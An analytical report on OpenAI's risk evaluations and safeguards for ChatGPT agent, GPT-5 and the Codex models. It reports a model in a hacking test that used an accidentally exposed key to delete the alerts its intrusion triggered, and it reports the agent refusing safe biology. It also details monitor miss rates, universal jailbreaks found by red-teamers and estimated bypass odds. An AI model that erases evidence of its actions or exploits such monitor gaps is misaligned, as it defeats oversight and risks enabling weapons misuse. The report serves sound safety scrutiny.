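OpenAI reported no gain over o3 in AI self-improvement. It gave the agent four tests: multiple-choice questions from its own job interviews; SWE-bench Verified; the test built from its employees' code changes; and PaperBench, which involves replicating published AI research. It had dropped the 18 coding questions from the interviews because models were already solving nearly all of them. Every model since o1 had scored about the same on the multiple-choice questions, so the comparison depends on the other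 three tests. On PaperBench, the agent scored much like o3, with or without browsing.

The August card complicates this. In it, ChatGPT agent has the highest score of any model on two tests that OpenAI hadn't reported for it in July:

- **MLE-bench**, the Kaggle competitions that OpenAI had also used for deep research. The agent earned at least a bronze medal in 9% of a subset of 30.
- **SWE-Lancer**, which uses paid freelance programming jobs.

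The agent did better than GPT-5 as well as o3 on both tests. OpenAI's statement that the agent showed no improvement was true of the four tests in the July card, but it would have been harder to defend if the card had included these two. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for leaving out SWE-Lancer, since an updated version of its dataset appeared on the day ChatGPT agent launched.

These results don't put the agent near High in AI self-improvement. Winning a bronze medal in 9% of competitions is poor by the standard of a research engineer. But when a fine-tuned model is compared with its parent, the choice of tests can determine whether any difference appears. A simple rule would be to run every test from the parent's system card. OpenAI didn't do that here, as it left out SWE-Lancer, which was in o3's card.

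### Why OpenAI had to test o3 again

The easiest way to compare a derivative with its parent is to test only the derivative and take the parent's scores from its system card. By July, three months after o3's release, several of o3's system card scores could no longer be used as a baseline.

| Test | o3 in April | What had changed by July | o3 in July | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 49% | Browsing on | 95% | 91% |
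| PersonQA (facts about people) | 59% | Browsing on | 97% | 94% |
| ProtocolQA | 43% | Stricter removal of contaminated answers | Below 42% | Below 42%, but above o3 |
| Professional hacking challenges | 59% | A harder set | Much lower | Slightly below o3 |

SimpleQA and PersonQA aren't tests of catastrophic risk, but they show the problem most clearly. On SimpleQA, the agent scores 91% and o3 with a browser scores 95%. The agent's score looks like a huge advance only next to o3's April score, which was obtained without a browser. The four-point gap between the agent and o3 with a browser may not be real either. OpenAI looked into it and found that the agent's more thorough research had sometimes exposed possible errors in the official answers, for example where Wikipedia was wrong.

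On ProtocolQA, comparing ChatGPT agent with o3's original score would have hidden the only clear gain among the four biology tests. OpenAI originally reported 43% for a helpful-only o3 with browsing, just above the median scientist's 42%, but further decontamination pushed o3's score below that median. The agent also scored below 42%, so it would have looked worse than o3 next to the old figure, though it did better than o3 under the same conditions.

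By August, OpenAI was using both blocked websites and a classifier on this test, and reviewing every flagged attempt by hand. Each of these steps can improve between releases, so a parent model's score with browsing soon goes out of date, even if the model and the questions stay the same.

OpenAI had changed its hacking challenges. It added more recent ones, balanced the types across the difficulty levels, and removed some that were trivial or didn't test useful skills. Models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set. If that is a proportion of the old score, o3's 59% on professional challenges would have fallen to about 30–41%. A derivative that solved a quarter more challenges than o3 would then have scored 37–52%, and would have looked worse than o3 when compared with the old 59%. OpenAI avoided this misleading comparison by running o3 and o4-mini on the new challenges too.

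The tests kept changing. PaperBench had shrunk to ten papers by July. In August, SecureBio's virology questions began to require every correct answer instead of one, and the human baseline went from an average of 40% to a median of 22.1%. The agent's July score on those questions was therefore also out of date, a month after OpenAI had published it.

These changes mostly made the tests better, so freezing the tests would be a bad solution. Re-running the parent whenever a test changes works well, as long as the parent is still available. o3 is no longer in ChatGPT, and its launch post (OpenAI, 2025) now has a notice that the model is deprecated in the API. OpenAI can presumably still run o3 internally. Once API access ends, an outside group such as SecureBio will need OpenAI's help to run it, or will have to rely on its old scores.

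## Setting a verdict on inconclusive evidence: the precautionary High for biology

Based on test scores alone, OpenAI could have rated ChatGPT agent below High, like o3, in all three categories. It did so for AI self-improvement and for cybersecurity, where the first High rating came later, with a coding model. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI decided to treat the agent as High, although it couldn't show that the agent had reached the threshold.

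### Why OpenAI chose High

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the threshold for High. But its earlier models were already on the cusp of High, and the agent was slightly better. OpenAI wrote that any one recent gain might look minor, but that together such gains could carry a model over the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group therefore recommended treating the release as High, and OpenAI put the matching safeguards in place.

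Treating a model as High means applying the safeguards for that level without deciding whether the model has reached it. Press coverage sometimes blurred this distinction. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, writes that the classification means the model can give novices meaningful help, though the article later reports that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence of this.

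Such evidence would be hard to get. The threshold concerns what a novice could make, while most of OpenAI's tests consist of questions about laboratory work. A closer test would give novices a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, and compare those who have the model with those who don't. In June 2025, a month before the agent's launch, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said the company was still investing in such studies. OpenAI also conceded that its assessments depend on hard-to-test assumptions about how people would build a biological weapon. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes much of the disagreement among experts to the absence of any AI-enabled biological attack so far. OpenAI said in June that it would be unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

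Suppose safeguards do harm *C*, in lost engineering time and refused questions from honest biologists, and not having them does harm *L* if the model is above the High threshold. If the probability that it is above the threshold is *p*, the safeguards are worth having when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If *L* is fifty times *C* (an invented figure), any probability above 2% is enough. OpenAI published no estimate of this kind, but the probability could be far above 2% even without definitive evidence.

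OpenAI had also already done much of the preparation for a High classification. In June it predicted that upcoming models would reach High, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). By then OpenAI had tested early versions of the safeguards on o3.

If OpenAI had counted ChatGPT agent as a derivative of o3, it might have been able to rely on its framework's presumption against additional safety measures. OpenAI added the measures even though it described the rise in capability as incremental.

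Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision more forcefully than the system card does. In posts quoted by Nolan, Barak called it "deeply irresponsible" to release such a model without comprehensive mitigations, even if nobody could be sure that it would enable a novice. Barak argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. An agent without safeguards could supply some of the missing knowledge, but it would help less with laboratory skill, which the experts who tried the agent thought an undergraduate would still need.

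The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised the launch of deep research, strongly approved this time. He argued that a developer should add safeguards once it might need them, without waiting for proof. He noted that Anthropic had already taken similar precautions, and found it implausible that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger for effect. But he also thought that outsiders can hardly verify how real such efforts are, and didn't expect this approach to be enough for later models.

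### How gains too small to measure can add up

An invented example shows why OpenAI worried about small gains. Suppose a biology test has 200 questions, and a developer treats a score of 60% as a sign that a model may have reached High. The developer releases five models, each built on the last. The margin of error on the difference between two scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ is 1.96 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/200).

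| Invented model | Score | Gain over its parent | Margin of error on that gain | Gain over model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46% | – | – | – |
| B | 50% | 4 points | ±9.8 | 4 points |
| C | 54% | 4 points | ±9.8 | 8 points |
| D | 58% | 4 points | ±9.7 | 12 points |
| E | 62% | 4 points | ±9.6 | 16 points |

A tester who compares each model only with its parent finds a gain well inside the margin of error four times in a row, and could conclude each time that nothing has changed, even though model E has crossed the line. The tester would have seen the trend at model D, one release before E, by comparing it with A, because D's 12-point gain over A already exceeds the margin of error.

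If the developer insists on proof that a model is above the 60% threshold, the warning comes even later. E's score has a margin of error of 6.7 points, so its true success rate could be as low as 55%. A model would need to score about 67% for the bottom of its margin to clear 60%. If scores rise four points per release, that would take two more models.

The argument works only if most of the gains are real. If all five models were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, A and E would probably score about the same. In OpenAI's July results, the agent beat o3 on some biology tests but not on others.

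The rise is clearer over a longer period. On the protocol questions, o3-mini scored 23%, deep research 28% and o3 originally 43%, although o3's score came from a helpful-only version and later fell. Later results continued to rise. On SecureBio's virology test, o3 scored 42% in August 2025, and a later OpenAI model, tested before its release, scored 52%, more than any human expert who had taken it.

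### If the agent is no better than o3

It seems inconsistent to classify ChatGPT agent as High but not o3 when they score about the same. Either o3 was also near or over the threshold, or the agent's tools account for the different classification.

SecureBio found that the agent was better than o3 at combining many sources, which is some evidence that its tools explain the different labels. But browsing alone can't explain them, because deep research could already browse in February. The explanation would have to be the combination of longer searches, a terminal and better access to obscure publications. OpenAI gave a different reason, a small improvement over earlier models, and didn't mention tools when giving it.

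OpenAI came closer to accepting that o3 was near the threshold, since it described its earlier models as already on the cusp. Any threshold will separate some nearly identical models, which explains how o3 and the agent could get different labels. But once OpenAI had decided that being close to the threshold was a reason for caution, it's unclear why o3 should keep its label.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who analyses AI companies' safety claims, agreed that the agent might have dangerous capabilities, but argued that OpenAI hadn't ruled them out in its earlier models either. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and the company had never explained why this didn't amount to meaningful help for a novice. A possible answer is that a novice also has to know what to ask and then do the laboratory work. OpenAI made a similar argument for o3-mini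 in January, but its published summary for o3 doesn't repeat it.

OpenAI kept o3 available under its old rating and still counted it among its live models in August. Deep research also remained a separate option in ChatGPT. The framework applies to new and updated deployments, so it didn't require OpenAI to rate o3 again when a closely related model received a higher rating.

Both products had some protection. By June, OpenAI had rolled out initial versions of the safeguards it planned for High on "many current models, like o3". It also reported that it had biology monitors on every product that used its frontier models. That presumably included deep research, although OpenAI didn't name it.

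But o3 lacked the agent's newer refusal training. OpenAI tested both models on prompts from biologists who had tried to extract dangerous information, and on a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 replied safely to 82.9% of the first set and 89.9% of the second, compared with 87.9% and 96.9% for the agent. On the traffic-like prompts, o3 gave unsafe replies about three times as often. Someone the agent refused could have asked o3 the same question, and OpenAI doesn't report whether o3 had the agent's newer monitor by then.

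### What the label triggered

OpenAI worked with outside experts in biosecurity and virology to develop a threat model, a description of how someone might use the agent's help to obtain a weapon, and designed the agent's safeguards around it. The main route is the one described in the High threshold, in which a novice acquires or makes a known threat. OpenAI also covered experts who get help with known threats, although this route falls outside the definition of High.

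OpenAI concluded that an attacker would need to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. A single harmful answer would therefore usually do limited damage, but a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question, could help the attacker throughout a project. OpenAI made preventing universal jailbreaks the main aim of its safeguards.

To decide what to block, OpenAI sorted biological content into three groups. The first is help with weapons, which has almost no legitimate use, and OpenAI trained the agent always to refuse it. The second is high-risk dual-use biology, meaning detailed help that could serve either vaccine research or an attack, and here the agent should give only general answers. The third is basic science, which the agent can explain normally. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran, a consultant to NTI, a nonprofit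 that works on nuclear and biological threats, compares the scheme to a traffic light.

Training doesn't prevent every bad answer, so OpenAI put a two-stage monitor on all the agent's traffic. It checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. A fast classifier first picks out anything related to biology. A slower reasoning model then decides which category the content belongs to and whether the user may see it.

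For each stage, OpenAI reports **recall**, the share of target content that a filter catches, and **precision**, the share of flagged content that is target content.

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from everything else | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous biology from other biology | 0.838 | 0.647 |

Suppose 100 dangerous replies reach the reasoning monitor. With a recall of 0.838, it catches about 84 and misses about 16. With a precision of 0.647, it flags roughly 130 replies in total, about 46 of which are acceptable.

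OpenAI chose to favour recall over precision, accepting more false alarms so that the filter would miss less, and set the topic classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content. False alarms at that stage do little harm because the reasoning monitor checks whatever the classifier flags, but a false alarm from the monitor can block a legitimate answer. Red-teamers reported this kind of overcaution in 25 of their 179 submissions, saying that the agent had been too restrictive with safe biology.

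The reasoning monitor's recall is well below the 98.7% that OpenAI reported for o3's monitor in April, and below the "near perfection" that Axios quoted OpenAI as needing in June. But the new test is much harder than ordinary traffic, because OpenAI built it partly from jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and added borderline cases. Neither the new score nor o3's shows how often a monitor misses something in real use.

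On the biologists' prompts, the agent replied unsafely 12.1% of the time. If the two monitor stages performed as they did in their own tests, together they would catch about 80% of those replies (0.960 × 0.838), so about 2.4% of attempts would get through. By this rough calculation, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 91% chance of at least one success.

This assumes that the layers fail independently, which is too optimistic because a prompt that confuses the agent may also confuse a monitor. But it also overstates the risk in another way, because one success is far from enough to build a weapon and OpenAI could ban the user well before the hundredth attempt.

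Bans therefore matter a lot. OpenAI scans conversations with automated systems, has biology experts review suspicious users, and may notify the police in extreme cases. It tested this process on two days of red-teaming traffic. Every active red-teamer was queued for human review, and staff banned their accounts. Stein-Perlman doubted that bans would stop a determined person, who could use several accounts. OpenAI has measures against people who return under another account, but it published no results for them.

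OpenAI also set up a bug bounty in which invited researchers look for a single jailbreak that works on a whole series of questions. A response team patches the weaknesses these researchers find, along with those that turn up on social media or in the agent's traffic.

Much of the burden of these restrictions falls on biologists who have good reasons for asking dangerous-sounding questions. In response, OpenAI was still preparing a trusted access programme in July. It would give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence detailed answers to dual-use questions, but no help with weapons. The programme would add back some risk, because safety would depend partly on how well those customers protect their own access.

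The framework also requires security controls at High, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any monitor. OpenAI described these controls only briefly, listing restrictions on access, hardened infrastructure, limits on data leaving its systems, and monitoring. Stein-Perlman found the description empty and pointed out that OpenAI never clearly stated whether it met its own security standard for High, though an outsider would have trouble checking such a statement.

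### What outside testers found

Sixteen red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety tried to bypass early versions of the safeguards. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three weaknesses, each of which let an attacker past some of the layers but not all. It considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, which could become a single point of failure.

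The UK government's AI Security Institute had more information, including OpenAI's policy text and the monitor's reasoning. Over four rounds it found seven universal attacks. Some of this work started on o3 with an earlier version of the safeguards, and all seven attacks later worked on early versions of the agent. Weaknesses in safeguards, like capabilities, can evidently pass from one model to the next in the same family. One practical advantage of testing the older model first is that OpenAI could start fixing weaknesses before it had a finished product.

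OpenAI patched all seven attacks and planned to give the institute the updated system, but didn't report another round of attacks on the patched version. As Stein-Perlman noted, this leaves it unclear how hard it is to find new weaknesses.

OpenAI also cited its quiz study with novices as evidence that users can't collect dangerous information bit by bit. The study is weak evidence for this, because its quizzes lasted only an hour and OpenAI's threat model involves weeks or months of work.

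### Relying on safeguards to justify release

Before ChatGPT agent, OpenAI could argue that someone who got past a model's refusals would still gain too little help to cause a catastrophe. A jailbreak was a problem, but it didn't undermine the case for releasing the model. OpenAI can't use that argument for a model that may be over the threshold, so releasing one is justified only if the safeguards work. Stein-Perlman noted that this was the first time OpenAI's safety case had depended on its safeguards.

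OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It considered the remaining risk acceptable because such jailbreaks are hard to find, it can ban people who look for them, and it expected to learn quickly of any that became public. The last reason applies to hobbyists and researchers, who like to publish what they find, but not to attackers, who have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret.

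Stein-Perlman thought the weakest assumption was that users wouldn't be able to jailbreak the system persistently, but rated OpenAI's work overall as about as good as Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than every other AI company's. Stein-Perlman also worried less about misuse through a product than about stolen weights and misaligned models.

Teran was more enthusiastic and presented OpenAI's approach as an example for the industry, especially its decision to classify the agent as High without definitive evidence. But Teran still wanted to know how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks in practice, how OpenAI would vet trusted users, and how fast it could detect and stop an attack.

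Both assessments depend mostly on what OpenAI chose to do and disclose. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes Transformer's remark that humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies". The remark was fair in July 2025, when SB 53 wasn't yet law. But because the evidence was so mixed, OpenAI could have rated the agent below High even if the law had required it to follow the framework.

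This kind of safety case is also harder to carry over to a derivative model. OpenAI can keep the High label without new capability tests, but it still has to check that the extra training hasn't weakened the model's refusals and that the new product has all the monitors.

### GPT-5 gets the same label

On 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI cited the agent as the precedent and again acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence. This time, its main reason was to prepare for future updates to gpt-5-thinking, which might be more capable.

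| Model | Level in biology | OpenAI's main reason | Safe replies to biologists' prompts | Safe replies to traffic-like prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Below High | On the cusp, but not over the threshold | 82.9% | 89.9% |
| ChatGPT agent | Treated as High | Small gains over models already close to the threshold | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Treated as High | Readiness for more capable updates | 92.1% | 95.7% |

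OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking and found little change from o3. On a new set of 156 questions about errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, gpt-5-thinking beat o3 by one percentage point. SecureBio judged the two models broadly similar, and they scored 41.4% and 42.0% on its virology test.

These results make o3's old label look even stranger, because a model with about the same biological capability was now treated as High. The best defence is that OpenAI was replacing o3, so a new rating would have achieved little, whereas it planned to keep updating gpt-5-thinking.

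Starting a parent model at High also deals with accumulating gains. If the developer in the invented example had treated model B as High, C, D and E would have inherited the label and the safeguards, and nobody would have had to notice when a model crossed 60%. But the label becomes less informative, because a model near the threshold and a much more capable successor both carry it.

OpenAI took similar care with gpt-5-thinking-pro, which has the same weights as the ordinary version but uses more computation for each answer. It relied on the ordinary version's results for general safety tests, but measured the pro version's biology scores separately because the model was near the High threshold and extra computation could raise its scores.

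OpenAI was less careful with the monitors. It used the same two as for ChatGPT agent and republished their scores without retesting them. But the replies they had to judge were different, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give a safe partial answer where older models would have refused outright. That might produce more replies near the border between acceptable and dangerous, which are difficult for a monitor to classify.

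Red-teamers did test GPT-5's safeguards as a whole. Nineteen people with PhDs in biology reported 46 potential jailbreaks after about 380 hours of work. Three of the reports contained specific information that OpenAI thought would be practically useful for a weapon, and OpenAI found that its monitor would have blocked all three. The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer of the safeguards. OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the system card on launch day, though it expected that anyone developing such an attack would trigger many warnings and eventually be banned.

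GPT-5 was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and offered through its API. OpenAI can ban a ChatGPT user who asks a dangerous question, but an API request comes through another company's software, so OpenAI may not be able to tell whether the developer or one of its customers is responsible. It therefore added a way for developers to identify individual users, so that it could block one person without cutting off a whole company. It could also hold back a flagged user's answers until the monitor had checked them. ChatGPT agent had not needed these measures because OpenAI offered it only in ChatGPT.

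## Coding models that reached a threshold before the general model

OpenAI followed codex-1 with GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and released three more major coding models by February 2026. It tested all four for hacking ability, and the last, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first OpenAI model to get the High label in cybersecurity. The first general-purpose model with that label, GPT-5.4 Thinking, came out a month later.

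| Model | Parent | Biology | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5 | High, inherited from GPT-5 | Below High, after new tests without published scores | Not mentioned |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | An unnamed update | High as for GPT-5, with new tests | Below High, after new tests | Below High, after new tests |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 | High as for earlier GPT-5 models, with new tests | Below High, after new tests | Below High, after new tests |
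| GPT-5.3-Codex | No single parent named | High as for earlier GPT-5 models, with new tests | Treated as High, after new tests | Below High, after new tests |

### GPT-5-Codex: new hacking tests, but no scores

GPT-5-Codex is GPT-5 with more reinforcement learning on coding tasks. OpenAI described the extra training much as it had for codex-1, as an emphasis on human-like coding style. It had argued that this training left codex-1's frontier capabilities largely unchanged. It didn't repeat that argument for GPT-5-Codex, which had improved significantly on capture-the-flag challenges and on the cyber range, OpenAI's set of simulated network attacks. This weakens the case for OpenAI's conclusion about codex-1, because similar training improved the model's hacking ability when OpenAI measured it.

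OpenAI published the range results two months later in its report on the next Codex model. GPT-5-Codex had completed two of four scenarios, and GPT-5 had completed none.

In biology, OpenAI kept GPT-5's High label and safeguards and reported no new tests. This was fairly safe, since only a rise to Critical would have required more. OpenAI didn't mention AI self-improvement, which is odd for a model that writes software.

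### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: an unnamed parent

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the model as built on an update to the company's "foundational reasoning model". OpenAI had trained that update to work as an agent in software, mathematics, medicine and other fields. GPT-5.1 is the most likely base, because OpenAI compares the new model with it throughout the card, but OpenAI never states that one came from the other. Outsiders therefore can't tell which earlier model's risk verdict could have been applied to the new one. OpenAI tested the new model in all three risk categories, so its verdict didn't depend on which model it came from.

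On biology questions about tacit knowledge, the model scored 77%, a record for OpenAI and just under the experts' consensus score of 80%. But it refused every long written question about creating a biological threat, so that test could not measure its knowledge. OpenAI had used a helpful-only version of o3 to avoid such refusals. It dropped the long questions for the later Codex models. In February, it explained that it counts refusals as correct answers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. This rule is cautious, but the resulting score is uninformative when a model refuses every question.

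In AI self-improvement, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beat GPT-5.1 on all five tests but remained below the High threshold. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR considered the result in line with the existing trend.

### From 27% to 76% in three months

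Hacking scores rose much faster. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) puts success on capture-the-flag challenges at 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Both figures probably refer to professional-level challenges, the only level OpenAI reported in November. GPT-5 had shown no such gain over o3, and the security company XBOW (2025) noted that it scored slightly lower on OpenAI's own chart.

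The November score allows twelve attempts at each challenge, and the August score probably does too. If every challenge were equally hard, a model would need to succeed on about 2.6% of attempts to score 27%, and about 11% to score 76%. Real challenges vary a lot in difficulty, so these rates are only illustrative, but they show that a model can get a high score while failing most of its attempts.

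At least four things could have contributed to the increase: the coding training, a newer base model, longer working memory and different test conditions. The four range scenarios that OpenAI gave to all the models help separate the effects of the first two.

| Model | Difference from GPT-5 | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-5-Codex | Coding training | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5.1 | Newer general model | 1 of 4 |
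| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Newer base, coding training and longer working memory | 4 of 4 |

Coding training alone seems to have helped, since GPT-5-Codex passed two scenarios that GPT-5, the model it was fine-tuned from, had failed. The newer general model also did slightly better than GPT-5. Four scenarios are too few to measure the size of either effect.

OpenAI attributes much of the improvement to compaction, which lets a model compress its working history and continue a task. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hacking tools produce long logs that fill it quickly. OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to ten windows on a task. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) also reports that OpenAI linked the recent gains to models working longer on their own, which makes brute-force attacks more practical.

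The best evidence that compaction improved the model's results in OpenAI's tests comes from Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which tested the finished model without making full use of compaction. Irregular found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about as good as GPT-5 or slightly worse. It solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium and one hard. The same weights therefore showed a big advance in OpenAI's tests but none in Irregular's. Differences between the challenges may explain part of this gap, and METR found no significant benefit from compaction in its own tests.

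A newer base model could also have achieved much of the same improvement. In December, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model, was about as good at hacking overall as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 11 points lower on one benchmark, and OpenAI pointed out that only the Codex model could work across several context windows.

Irregular's results depend a lot on test conditions. In August, GPT-5 had 50 turns per challenge and succeeded 49% of the time on network attacks. In December, GPT-5.2 Thinking had 1,000 turns, on what may have been a different selection of challenges, and succeeded 100% of the time. Results can differ even for the same model, as GPT-5.2 Thinking's success rate at evading detection was 73% in December and 53% when Irregular ran it again for a February comparison.

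OpenAI could have separated these causes by running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with compaction turned off, but it published no such test. The cause doesn't affect the risk verdict, because users get the weights and compaction together, but it does matter for predicting the next derivative. If compaction caused most of the rise, adding it to an older model could raise that model's hacking ability without new training on code.

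The Safety Advisory Group left GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but recommended harder tests, faster work on safeguards, and more care to ensure that outside testers could bring out a model's full ability. In December OpenAI announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, which is nearly the opposite of its framework's presumption about derivatives.

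### How OpenAI ruled out High

From November, OpenAI based its cybersecurity assessments on three tests. It had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out a whole attack, and doing so consistently. Professional capture-the-flag challenges test the first skill, and the cyber range tests the second.

An attacker who often makes mistakes is easier to notice and can't expand an operation safely, so OpenAI used CVE-Bench to test the models' consistency. The benchmark consists of real flaws in free web applications. The model has to find and exploit each flaw without a description of it or access to the source code. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges and, from December, averaged the results of three attempts at each.

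OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests necessary for High but not sufficient, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The simulated networks, for example, have no defenders who could interrupt the model.

By this method, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex, released on 18 December 2025, still wasn't consistent enough for High. OpenAI calls it a version of GPT-5.2 and tested it alongside GPT-5.2 Thinking in all three categories. The two scored about the same on unpublished lab protocols and on reproducing code changes by OpenAI's staff. On the cyber range, GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight of eleven scenarios and GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven, but the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine.

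### The first High in cybersecurity

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February, describes a model that combines the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. The card doesn't say whether the new model started from either of them. Both earlier models were High in biology and below High in the other two categories, so the new model would have inherited the same classifications from either.

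GPT-5.3-Codex scored similarly to GPT-5.2-Codex on the biology tests where OpenAI compared them. In AI self-improvement, it came close to GPT-5.2-Codex at reproducing code changes and did slightly worse at diagnosing problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects. In cybersecurity, however, it became the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability in cybersecurity, but it could no longer rule this out, so it treated the model as High as a precaution.

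The new model scored about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex on two of the three tests. Their capture-the-flag scores were equal, and the new model led on CVE-Bench by 90% to 87%. That gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, far too few to establish a real difference.

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better on the range, passing 12 of 15 scenarios compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. It passed five that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, although GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed two of those. It failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed through an unintended weakness, which OpenAI had since fixed.

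In one of the newly solved scenarios, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and break in. Earlier models had done this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another, the model had to keep control of a compromised machine over unreliable communication channels. It also found a security key in a log that OpenAI had exposed by mistake, and used it to delete the alerts its intrusion had triggered.

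A model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass about 56% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence of the consistency that the High threshold requires.

Irregular's results were less dramatic:

| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Below 86% | 87% | 90% | 86% |
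| OpenAI's cyber range (15 scenarios) | 7 passed, 4 not attempted | 8 passed | 12 passed | 11 passed |
| Irregular: network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% | 88% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% | 73% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% | 48% |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios | 1 solved | None | None | 5 of 11 |

In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex through the Codex program and the two older models through its own software, so part of the difference may come from the setup. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High label a "conservative deployment posture" and describes GPT-5.3-Codex as strong on well-defined tasks but weak at long-term planning. This fits a precautionary label, but also makes it less certain that the coding model was ahead of the general one.

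According to SecurityBrief Asia, OpenAI says it also trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities. That training alone gave OpenAI reason to believe that the model's hacking ability had risen, which is enough to overturn the framework's presumption.

### What OpenAI did about it

For cybersecurity, OpenAI adapted the two-stage monitor from its biology safeguards. It could switch suspicious users to a less capable model, and frequent users of the riskier functions had to verify their identity through a trusted access programme.

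The monitor was weaker than the one for biology. On a deliberately difficult test, it caught 88.8% of the dangerous answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on every test prompt. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours, although it required many retries. OpenAI decided that these findings shouldn't delay the release, because the monitor was only one of several layers.

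The red-teamers worked with GPT-5.2 Thinking and then GPT-5.2-Codex, with the monitor attached. OpenAI carried over the safeguard results from these older models because it thought a newer model was unlikely to change them much. It refused to do the same with the older models' capability verdict.

### GPT-5.4 Thinking catches up

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March, covers the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI again ran tests in all three categories. It kept the High label in biology and found no plausible chance that the model reached High in AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that the model closely matched GPT-5.3-Codex, and it treated the new model as High for the same reason.

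GPT-5.4 Thinking's score on CVE-Bench is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier verdict on GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in about 88 of 102 attempts, one fewer than GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote in December that GPT-5.2-Codex's result missed the threshold, but in March it found that GPT-5.4 Thinking met all three thresholds. OpenAI may have changed the threshold, rerun the older model or considered the kind of mistakes as well as their number. Outsiders can't tell because OpenAI hasn't published the thresholds.

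OpenAI based the safeguards on those for GPT-5.3-Codex but stopped switching suspicious users to a weaker model. For customers whose data it doesn't retain, it began blocking individual dangerous messages unless the customer had trusted access. For other customers, it relied on monitoring and action against accounts.

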